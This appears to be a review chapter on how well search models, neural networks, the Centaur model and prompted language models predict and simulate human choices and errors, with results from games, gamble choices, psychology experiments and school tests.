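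The search model preferred a different move from the player's in 2.7 million test positions. Studying these misses directly was not much help, because most positions after the opening occur only once and a miss may just be an unpredictable move. In many of the worst cases, the player had overlooked an immediate win or seemed to move at random, and the network often hadn't predicted the move either. The researchers therefore looked for positions where the model disagreed most with the network, and tried three repairs:

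- Players like to open in a corner, especially the upper left, although this has no strategic benefit. Adding a preference for corners improved the predictions slightly.
- The model often failed to block an immediate loss. It gave the blocking move a low value and pruned it before seeing why it mattered. People don't systematically make this mistake, and giving extra weight to the opponent's threats fixed it.
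- Players sometimes seemed to build or block lines that had no room left for four pieces. Adding these lines to the model fixed the positions that had suggested the idea but made predictions slightly worse overall.

The second repair, which helped most, corrected a blunder that the model made and people usually avoid. This shows that a plausible account of how people think can predict mistakes they rarely make. Together, the first two repairs reduced cross-entropy by only 0.03, about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network. The network had learned many other regularities that the researchers could not yet describe.

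### Playing a game for the first time

People often have to make decisions in situations for which no large record exists. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions using 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules, and in some of them a player who completes a line loses.

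Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. It values each move by how much it helps the player complete a line and how much it blocks the opponent, then chooses a move using a softmax over those values. The team compared it with an Expert Gamer based on the four-in-a-row work, which searches about five moves deep and evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way.

In one experiment, 302 people played some of the games against each other, playing each game only once. The Intuitive Gamer predicted their 9,892 moves best. The Expert Gamer improved on the assumption that every legal move is equally likely, but only a quarter as much as the Intuitive Gamer did. It often favored strong moves that beginners would find strange. It also spread its predictions over many moves when its search showed that a position was lost, although people still preferred some moves to others.

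The model worked less well in games where completing a line loses. Late in a game, versions that searched deeper did about as well, perhaps because people think further ahead when fewer moves are left. On some crowded boards, both models were too confident that the player would find a winning or blocking move.

Softmax choice failed in the earlier chess example because it used each move's true chance of winning. The Intuitive Gamer uses each move's apparent value after a brief look, so it can assign a higher probability to a tempting mistake than to a better move.

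The researchers also asked 238 people to estimate, before playing, how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. The Intuitive Gamer can make the same estimates by playing a few games against itself. Its estimates explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgments, which is about as much as the noise in those judgments allows. The Expert Gamer's estimates explained 65%. The Intuitive Gamer best matched how much people disagreed with one another when it simulated about six games per person. Collins and colleagues therefore describe people's reasoning as fast, because it uses few simulated games, and flat, because it looks only one move ahead.

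### Better predictions or less data?

If a theory's only benefit is to reduce the data a network needs, that benefit should disappear once the network has been trained on enough choices. This happened when Bourgin's team pretrained a network on BEAST and then trained it on the full online data set. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) also found that a network could predict choices better than existing theories, this time in simple two-player games, where each player's payoff depends on what both choose. The study covered over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 games.

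The results for BEAST-GB suggest that a theory can still improve predictions when data are plentiful. The pretrained network's results may differ because pretraining only gives it a starting point, which later training can overwrite, whereas BEAST-GB uses the theory's prediction as an input every time. The models also learn in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the theory.

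Pretraining did seem to help when a network was tested on a different group of people. In the tests by Thomas and colleagues, a network trained only on online choices had an error of 0.0194 on the laboratory choices, and pretraining on BEAST lowered this to 0.0138. But BEAST's developers had built it to predict laboratory choices, so pretraining may have helped only because it gave the network information about how people choose in laboratories.

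A network can also use a process model's predictions without following its steps. BEAST simulates outcomes and combines the results, but Bourgin's network learned to approximate BEAST's predictions directly from the payoffs and probabilities, using three hidden layers and fewer than 10,000 parameters. This is evidence for the weak version of the thesis, since the network benefited from information about people's reasoning but stored it in another form. Producing the training data still required running BEAST, though a large enough record of real choices made even that unnecessary for predicting similar people.

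## If a model makes the same choices as people, does it think as they do?

The network that learned to reproduce BEAST's predictions came close to behavioral equivalence with BEAST, which means giving the same outputs, errors included, for the same inputs. But it lacked algorithmic fidelity because it reached those outputs by a different kind of steps. Comparing a model with people is harder because nobody has a full description of the steps people use. Much of the recent argument is about Centaur, a language model trained on choices from 160 psychology experiments.

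### Same choices, different steps

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and how its hardware carries it out. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs (behavioral equivalence), and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same procedure, built from the same basic operations (a strict form of algorithmic fidelity).

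Suppose a game has two buttons. One pays a coin every time and the other pays nothing, and occasionally they swap roles without warning. One player, the repeater, usually presses the same button as last time, whether or not it paid. Another, the learner, usually stays with a button that paid and switches away from one that didn't.

| Result of the last press | Repeater presses the same button | Learner presses the same button |
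|---|---|---|
| Paid | 90% | 90% |
| Paid nothing | 90% | 10% |

After a press that paid, both players wrongly move to the other button 10% of the time, so someone who saw only those turns couldn't tell the players apart. After a press that paid nothing, the repeater wrongly stays 90% of the time and the learner only 10%.

Some procedures work differently but give the same probabilities in every situation. A third player could match the learner by looking up each situation in a stored list of the learner's probabilities. The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine in 1981 to argue that behavior alone can't establish intelligence. It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and replies with the next line of one that begins like the conversation so far.

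Block's machine is possible only in principle. Each turn of the button game has four possible outcomes (two buttons, paid or not), so a list of all possible histories needs about a million entries for 10 turns and more than $10^{60}$ for 100. A real predictor has to use some shorter method to get from the history to the choice, but it may not be the method people use.

### How Centaur learned to predict people

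In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) first turned the records of 160 experiments into text. Each text covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and any feedback. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The tasks include remembering items, learning categories and playing slot machines with unknown payoffs.

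The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained small additions called adapters. Where a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $W$, the adapter changes the output to

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. $L_1$ has only eight columns and $L_2$ only eight rows. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ contain 128,000 between them. Over the whole model, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters.

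Training penalized Centaur for poor predictions of people's choices, but not of the rest of the text. Any internal procedure that predicted the choices equally well would have scored the same, whether or not it resembled human thinking.

### New people, new stories, new tasks

Binz's team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the others. They also tested it on experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain. In one, players choose a magic carpet that usually takes them to a particular place, then look for a reward there. Psych-101 has a version with spaceships. Another had three slot machines instead of two. A third used reasoning questions based on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, because the team had kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

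The table gives cross-entropy in natural-log units, each equal to about 1.44 bits. The specialist models are existing psychological models of each task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

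Centaur's score of 0.44 on familiar experiments means that it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialist models. It did better than the specialist model in all but one experiment.

The comparison puts the specialist models at a disadvantage. Each used one set of parameters for everybody, although psychologists usually fit such models to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In the game with three slot machines, the specialist model used parameters from a two-machine game and did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10. Centaur had also been trained on games with more than three machines, so the three-machine game was not very different from its training.

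The reasoning result is weaker than it looks, because Centaur typically gave the person's answer a probability of about 19%. LSAT questions normally offer five answers, and if these did too, random guessing would have given that answer a probability of 20%.

### Response times and brain activity

People tend to take longer to choose when they are less sure. Binz and colleagues therefore tested whether Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicts how long the person takes. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when two options are equally likely and about 0.29 bits when one has a 95% chance. Using nearly 4 million response times, they fitted a statistical model to each model's entropies. The fit with Centaur's entropies explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialist models'.

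These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers handled the data. In an earlier version, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), they did not take logarithms of the times and entropies, and the figures were 58%, 40% and 38%. The measure also counts variation that the statistical model attributes to differences between groups in the data, such as fast and slow participants, so not all of the 87% comes from Centaur's entropy. Centaur came first both times, which suggests that its uncertainty follows people's hesitation. But it performs about as much computation for an easy choice as for a hard one, so its uncertainty and their hesitation can't have quite the same cause.

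The team also compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people playing the vehicle game. They used the activity inside Centaur's layers to predict activity in each brain region, and this worked better than using Llama's. The few variables in a specialist model gave much worse predictions. For a second set of scans, taken while five people read 1,000 short sentences, fine-tuning improved the predictions only slightly. The average gain in correlation was 0.007, and no single layer showed a reliable gain.

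In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) repeated the vehicle-game tests with other language models. These models had no training on the task and only looked up a description of its structure, yet some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Models without task-specific training also showed high agreement with the brain scans. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to conclude from humanlike performance that a system works as people do. Their results show that quite different models can pass these tests, but not that Centaur works differently from people.

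### Beyond human limits

A model that thinks as people do should also fail where they fail. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur does. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a *Science* story that Kritik Bakis reposted, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, which no person can do.

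The digit result arises because the whole list remains in the text that Centaur receives, so the model can copy from it, whereas a person has to hold the digits in memory. Centaur could still predict people well in memory experiments with lists of the usual length, by having learned how people perform on those lists without having the limit that makes them forget.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Binz's team never put Centaur through severe tests, and that even a model that passed them might not explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, arguing that Centaur could probably learn any behavior with statistical regularities, human or not.

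Binz's team did test Centaur on nonhuman behavior. In a set of simple economic games, it predicted human players' moves with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial player with matched statistics with only 35%. People in the original study also found the artificial player harder to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur has picked up on things important for human cognition. The result shows that Centaur's training made it better at predicting people than at predicting this artificial player, but not what would happen if it were trained on the artificial player's moves, which is the possibility that *Not Even Wrong* raises.

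### Changing the instructions

If Centaur works through a task as a participant would, it should need the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, of Zhejiang University, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw and did.
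- They removed everything except the person's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

Centaur still predicted people better than the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false. With only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. But Centaur predicted best with the original text, so it did use some of what they removed. Live Science asked the Centaur team about the study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but received no response before publication.

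The false instruction is a fair test of a simulated participant, who should obey it, but a less fair test of a predictor, because the record that follows shows a person who often pressed other keys. A good predictor should conclude that this person wasn't following the instruction.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information more gradually, using eight smaller models that they had also trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

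$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{score with the altered text}}{\ln k - \text{score with the original text}},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $\ln k$ is the score for guessing evenly. With two options, a model whose score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48 has an $R$ of 0.84. The table shows averages over 27 experiments.

| Text the model receives | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
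| Brief instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of the details | −0.12 |
| Brief instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but what people saw and the feedback they received mattered a lot. A list of past choices was usually not enough. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar wording, though, because a negative $R$ means that the models did worse than guessing, and a model that only lacked information could have guessed.

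Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. This makes it unlikely that the models rely on a simple shortcut, at least the smaller ones tested here. But a model can use the same information as a person and still process it differently.

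### Small models that do as well

Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. A model with 0.6 billion parameters and larger adapters than Centaur's predicted new people's choices in familiar experiments as well as the team's own copy of Centaur did. The models' scores differed much more on new experiments. The first row of the table covers the eight main models, and lower scores are better.

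| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned models, best to worst | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Qwen3 14B, a general language model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |

All 14 fine-tuned models did better than the general model on familiar experiments, but only three of them did better on new ones. Models that are nearly indistinguishable on one set of inputs can differ widely on another, as the repeater and the learner do.

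Oh and Gobet suggest that the models come close to the noise ceiling for familiar experiments, though they admit that the training method might be limiting the scores. They would use the models to find where an existing theory could predict better, and don't offer them as theories of cognition.

Binz's team had already used Centaur in this way. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing good-or-bad ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team gave the records to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, where people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the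 two considerations.

The strict rule scored 181.7, the weighted average 71.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The weighted average, a short formula, predicted these people's choices about as well as Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter network. We can't tell from these scores whether the network or the people compute something like the formula. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

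### Playing without a person to follow

In most of these tests, the model sees the person's real choices up to that point and predicts only the next one. This can hide large differences between the model and the person. Between swaps in the button game, the learner presses the paying button 90% of the time, so it repeats its last press on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of turns. A model that always predicts a repeat will therefore be right 82% of the time, and no predictor could exceed 90%. But if that model plays the game on its own, it presses the paying button only half the time, because its rule doesn't depend on which button pays.

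Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on predicting a player's next choice and on playing by itself. In their first game, one slot machine paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 turns. A simple learning program stood in for the human players. Centaur predicted the program's next choice better than Llama did. But when each model played alone, Centaur adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched machines.

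The second game, the horizon task, assigns players' first four turns on two slot machines, then gives them either one free choice or six. People with six choices explore more, because they have longer to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialist model, but when it played the game itself, it didn't explore more with six choices than with one.

Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played the same game much as people do, with an average score of 54.1 compared with 52.8 for people. They also found that Centaur explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. This is harder to reconcile with the later result than the similar average scores, which could come from different patterns of choices.

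The third task was a card-sorting test that Centaur had not been trained on, in which people must work out a hidden rule that occasionally changes. People sometimes keep using the old rule or abandon the right one. Centaur made substantially more of both mistakes than people did. A specialist model came closer to people, but the researchers had fitted it to data from other students who took the same test.

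### Tests that bear on fidelity

An intervention can separate two explanations that fit the same behavior. For example, if people forget more digits when they have to count backwards while trying to remember them, a model that shares their memory process should forget more too, even if it has never seen records of anyone counting backwards.

Testing a model under new conditions is useful for a similar reason. A model with no memory limit can learn the mistakes people make on lists of up to six digits, but it will then probably fail to match their mistakes on lists of 20. Conditions far from the training data make better tests, because a model can often handle nearby ones by blending examples it has already seen.

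Predicting several measures at once is harder than predicting each separately. Suppose a planning model must search five moves deep to fit a player's choices but two moves deep to fit the same player's thinking times. It can fit either measure but not both, so its account of the steps must be wrong somewhere. Pylyshyn relied on this kind of evidence, arguing that two systems with the same procedure should take longer on the same inputs. Fitting a separate statistical model to the response times, as Binz's team did, is a weaker test because it adjusts the link between uncertainty and time to suit the data.

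A model could pass all these tests and still differ from people in some of its steps, so anyone who claims that it thinks as people do has to specify which steps must match. Da Pelo and colleagues quote Pylyshyn's warning that a model with no restrictions could be any computer program, while one with every restriction would be a whole human being. For the strong version of the thesis, the important step is searching for actions that serve a goal. These studies compared Centaur's outputs and internal activity with people's, but they did not test whether it searches for such actions.

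## Do language models make the mistakes of the people they simulate?

Centaur learned to predict people's behavior from millions of recorded choices. An easier method is to describe the person in a general language model's prompt, for example by asking it to answer as a 10-year-old would. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the most common way to simulate students with these models. The simulated people usually make too few mistakes, and they often make them on different questions than real people do.

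### Solving, playing and forecasting

Suppose 100 pupils work out 305 − 167. Sixty write 138, which is correct, 25 write 262, and 15 write something else. A researcher can ask a language model to do three things with this problem:

- solve it
- play a pupil, answering 100 times as a pupil would
- forecast how many pupils will write each answer

A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might solve the problem correctly, write 262 every time it plays a pupil, and still forecast the 60% and the 25% accurately. A model's own errors may also resemble people's when nobody asks it to imitate anyone.

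### Crowds that know too much

When Francis Galton recorded 787 guesses of an ox's weight in 1907, the median guess was only 9 pounds off, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tested whether a simulated crowd would vary like this. They asked several OpenAI models ten general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminum. Each prompt named a different participant, such as Ms. Olson, from a list of 1,500 names.

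The older models gave a spread of estimates. With the newest models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer. On the five questions with human data for comparison, the middle half of the simulated answers were identical. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion.

The models were reasonably good at simulating people in general. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of the 40 people in the original. The models' training data probably included accounts of Milgram's experiment, so the researchers also ran a new scenario of their own.

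GPT-4 was also too accurate when it wrote fiction. Aher and colleagues asked it for a story in which a five-year-old called Alice estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. Alice divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and gets 3,982 hours, which is correct to the nearest hour.

### Human-like errors that disappeared

If a rice cooker and a food processor cost \$200 together, and the processor costs \$40 more than the cooker, the cooker costs \$80. The tempting answer is \$160. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models 150 puzzles of this kind and 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. Research assistants wrote new versions of the questions so that the models couldn't repeat answers from their training data.

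Small early models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the puzzles and the correct one to 5.3%. It also accepted the false assumption in 72% of the other questions, although it gave the right facts when asked for them directly. Across all 200 questions, GPT-3 was right 10.5% of the time, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%.

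These were the models' own errors, since nobody had asked them to imitate a person. Weakening the Leela chess engine never made it play like a weak human, but language models went through a stage of making human-like errors on these puzzles. The difference is probably due to their learning from human writing. A researcher who used GPT-3 to predict people's answers would have done well partly because its abilities happened to be at the level where models make human-like errors.

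Newer models still have some human biases of their own, and the effect of capability on them depends on the kind of bias. In a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed for people. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks that depend on preferences, but the most advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks that depend on beliefs.

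### Forecasts of rational people

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested language models' forecasts on 9,831 of the choices between gambles collected by Bourgin's team. They asked five models which gamble a participant would choose. They also asked most of the models what share of people would choose each gamble, and which gamble they would choose themselves. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first.

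The table shows how strongly the forecasts of individual choices correlated with which gamble pays more on average and with what people chose.

| Source of the choices | Correlation with the higher average payoff | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
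| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |

After reasoning, the models made goal-based predictions, nearly always forecasting that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's own choices followed the same rule almost as closely, with a correlation of 0.90, so its forecasts for people barely differed from its own choices. When the researchers asked it to forecast monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

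Reasoning before answering improved the correlation with people's choices but increased the squared error for three of the four models tested with and without it. Part of this increase comes from the method. The reasoned answers to a given problem never varied, so the researchers used one answer per problem, which amounts to forecasting that either everyone or nobody will choose a gamble. If 60% of people choose it, a forecast that everyone will is 40 points off, even though it gets the majority right.

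In a second test, Liu's team compared how GPT-4o and people inferred someone's preferences from their choices. Both treated the person as largely rational, and their inferences correlated at 0.97. The researchers warn that a simulated person who is too rational can therefore seem realistic to a human judge, so seeming realistic is poor evidence that the simulation makes people's mistakes.

### Simulated pupils

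School tests are good for studying simulated mistakes because each question has a correct answer and real pupils' answers are on record. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to questions about short texts. They asked models to answer as a typical fifth-grader and told them that the student "may not always answer correctly". Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one real pupil.

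The researchers compared the simulations with half of the real pupils, who got 68.7% of their answers right. The first row of the table shows how closely the other half matched them. Score divergence measures how much the spread of scores differs between two groups, and is zero when there is no difference. The last column shows whether each group struggled with the same questions as the real pupils.

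| Who answered | Correct answers | Score divergence | Correlation of question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.246 |

Random guessing matched the pupils more closely than any of these models did, both in its spread of scores and in which questions it got wrong. The similarity in wrong questions is probably due to the question formats. A guesser is right half the time on true-or-false questions but rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes, and pupils also found the tick-box questions hardest.

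The comparison of scores is a little unfair. The prompt describes the same typical pupil every time, so nothing in it would lead the models to simulate both strong and weak readers. But this doesn't explain why the simulated typical pupil scores 97% when the real average is 69%.

Simulated students also outperform real ones on American tests. Education Week (2025) reports on a study that used mathematics and reading questions for grades 4, 8 and 12. No model produced simulated students who performed like real ones. When no prompt specified the grade, the simulated students scored 33 to 40 percentile points above the average student in reading.

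A good simulation should also choose the same wrong answers as pupils. There is less evidence on this, because Balog and Bakken scored each answer only as right or wrong. Ekaterina Kochmar, who worked on the American study, told Education Week that simulated students "fail in different ways than humans". A pupil might get a sum wrong by misunderstanding the order of operations, but a model would need a specific instruction to make that error. Whoever writes the prompt must then already know the mistake the simulation was supposed to predict.

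Real pupils' mistakes are also connected when they come from a bug. If a model playing one pupil skips a zero when borrowing in one problem and takes the smaller digit from the larger in the next, each answer looks realistic, but the two together don't fit a pupil with a consistent bug. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a valid simulation has to specify what the learner knows and how that changes, and that fluent conversation is not enough.

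Researchers can get consistent mistakes from a language model by training it to make them. Balog and Bakken describe work by Sonkar and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned language models to reproduce particular misconceptions in secondary-school algebra. This resembles running a buggy subtraction procedure and has the same drawback, which is that researchers must first build a list of misconceptions.

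### Forecasting what pupils find hard

A model that can't play a weak pupil might still be able to predict which questions weak pupils get wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of questions from four tests: an American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT. The researchers gave the models the correct answers, so the models didn't have to solve the questions. They compared the ratings with how hard the questions had been for real test-takers.

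A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a model put the questions in the right order of difficulty. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 across the four tests, GPT-5 averaged 0.34, and the mean for all the models was 0.28. The models tended to rate questions as too easy, and their ratings agreed more with one another than with the human results. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, the combined ratings of the 14 best models reached only about 0.66.

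Li and colleagues also had the models take the tests, and measured how hard each question was for the models as a group. This measure predicted human difficulty even worse than the ratings did, because many questions that were hard for people were easy for the models. So the ratings contained some information about people that the models' own errors did not.

### Why the models make too few mistakes

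Developers first train a base language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and gives correct, helpful answers. Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training caused hyper-accuracy, because the oldest models they tested didn't show it. But the newer models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

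*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base models with post-trained versions of the same models. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in a data set called Psych-201, and measured how much probability each model gave to those responses. The base model gave them more probability in almost every pair, whether the other version had been post-trained to follow instructions, to reason or to handle images.

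The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. But they grew between generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, as the table shows for instruction training.

| Generation | Cost of post-training (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so more capable models are not necessarily worse at it, at least before post-training.

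Training toward correct answers may explain part of the loss, which was greatest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model picks up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that reasoning training then overwrites them. A model can also lose human-like errors without growing larger. GPT-3's score on the puzzles rose from 10.5% to 77.5%, close to ChatGPT's, when Hagendorff and Fabi put 45 solved examples in the prompt.

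Post-training also reduces the variety of a model's responses. If 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B, a model that forecasts exactly this has a cross-entropy of 0.97 bits. If post-training raises its forecast for A to 95%, its top prediction is still right 60% of the time, but its cross-entropy rises to 1.77 bits. Binz and colleagues tested whether this loss of variety was the whole explanation. If it were, the post-trained models' top predictions should have been at least as accurate as the base models', but they were less accurate. Post-training must therefore also have changed which responses the models assigned the highest probability.

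Opinion surveys show the loss of variety more directly, because they have no correct answers for training to favor. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew survey of Americans. Models either played one respondent at a time or forecast the share of people who would give each answer. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and the real ones, using a measure that accounts for the order of the answers on their scale. Lower is better, and spreading people evenly over the four options would score 0.582.

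| Model | Playing respondents, base | Playing respondents, post-trained | Forecasting shares, base | Forecasting shares, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models were better at playing respondents, and the post-trained models were mostly better at forecasting. When playing respondents, two of the three post-trained models did worse than predicting an even split. Their answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared word pairs, even though the researchers had turned up the randomness. They also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, whereas the base models reduced them to about 70%.

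Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves the model with one main character, the helpful assistant, so a model prompted to play a respondent gives the assistant's impression of that person, which is closer to a stereotype. They acknowledge that post-training may simply make the output less random, and they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Their study is about opinions, so it doesn't show that a base model would choose the same wrong answers as pupils.

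The training text may contain few records of people's private mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that writers and editors remove many errors before publishing books and articles, which could lead a model to predict too few mistakes. They did not test this, and the results for base models count somewhat against it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that human dialogue is about as predictable to base models as their own output, but much less predictable to instruction-trained models. Still, a model could predict ordinary conversation well even if its training text included very few children's answers to reading tests.

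### What improves the match

Binz and colleagues added details about each person, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, to the records in Psych-201, but this barely changed how well the models predicted individuals. The details made little difference even in experiments on child development, where age should matter. Some of them may have been redundant because the records already contained the person's earlier responses.

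Richer information about people may improve simulations of them, though the following two studies are not mainly about mistakes. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans using surveys and interviews. It judged the simulations against how consistently the same people answered two weeks later, which estimates the noise ceiling. *HumanLM* (2026) reports that simulating a user's inner state works better than imitating the user's responses. It tested this partly by asking people to write replies to Reddit posts and then rank AI-generated replies by similarity to their own.

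Li and colleagues asked each model to rate the difficulty of the questions four times, once with no student in mind and once each for a weak, an average and a strong student. The separate prompts had inconsistent effects, but averaging the four ratings raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and the mean correlation across all models from 0.28 to 0.35.

Choosing a less capable model can also help. In *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students*, Que, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the skills of students and models on the same scales and paired each student with the most similar model. This pairing predicted students at every level of ability better than any single model did, but it requires records of each student's answers. Centaur is evidence that more training can help too, since it predicted people better than its base model did in Psych-201 experiments it had not been trained on.

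Balog and Bakken instead limited what the model could remember. In one version, the model reads the text once and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. In the other version, the model sees each question first and searches the text for at most two relevant facts. Balog and Bakken took both limits from research on human memory and did not fit them to the pupils' answers.

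| Model | Accuracy gap, prompt only | Accuracy gap, four facts | Difficulty correlation, prompt only | Difficulty correlation, two facts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 points | 3.7 points | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 points | 3.1 points | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 points | 12.9 points | 0.255 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 points | 9.1 points | 0.246 | 0.285 |

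The version that remembered four facts brought the overall scores much closer to the pupils', while the version that searched for two facts was better at identifying the hard questions. Neither did both well, and even the best correlation was about half the correlation of 0.895 between two groups of real pupils.

The researchers also tried to lower the scores without limiting memory. Asking the models to simulate a below-average pupil was unreliable and had little effect on one model. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones matched the average score exactly, but the correlation with the pupils' difficulties was close to zero because, as with noise in chess, the mistakes were in the wrong places.

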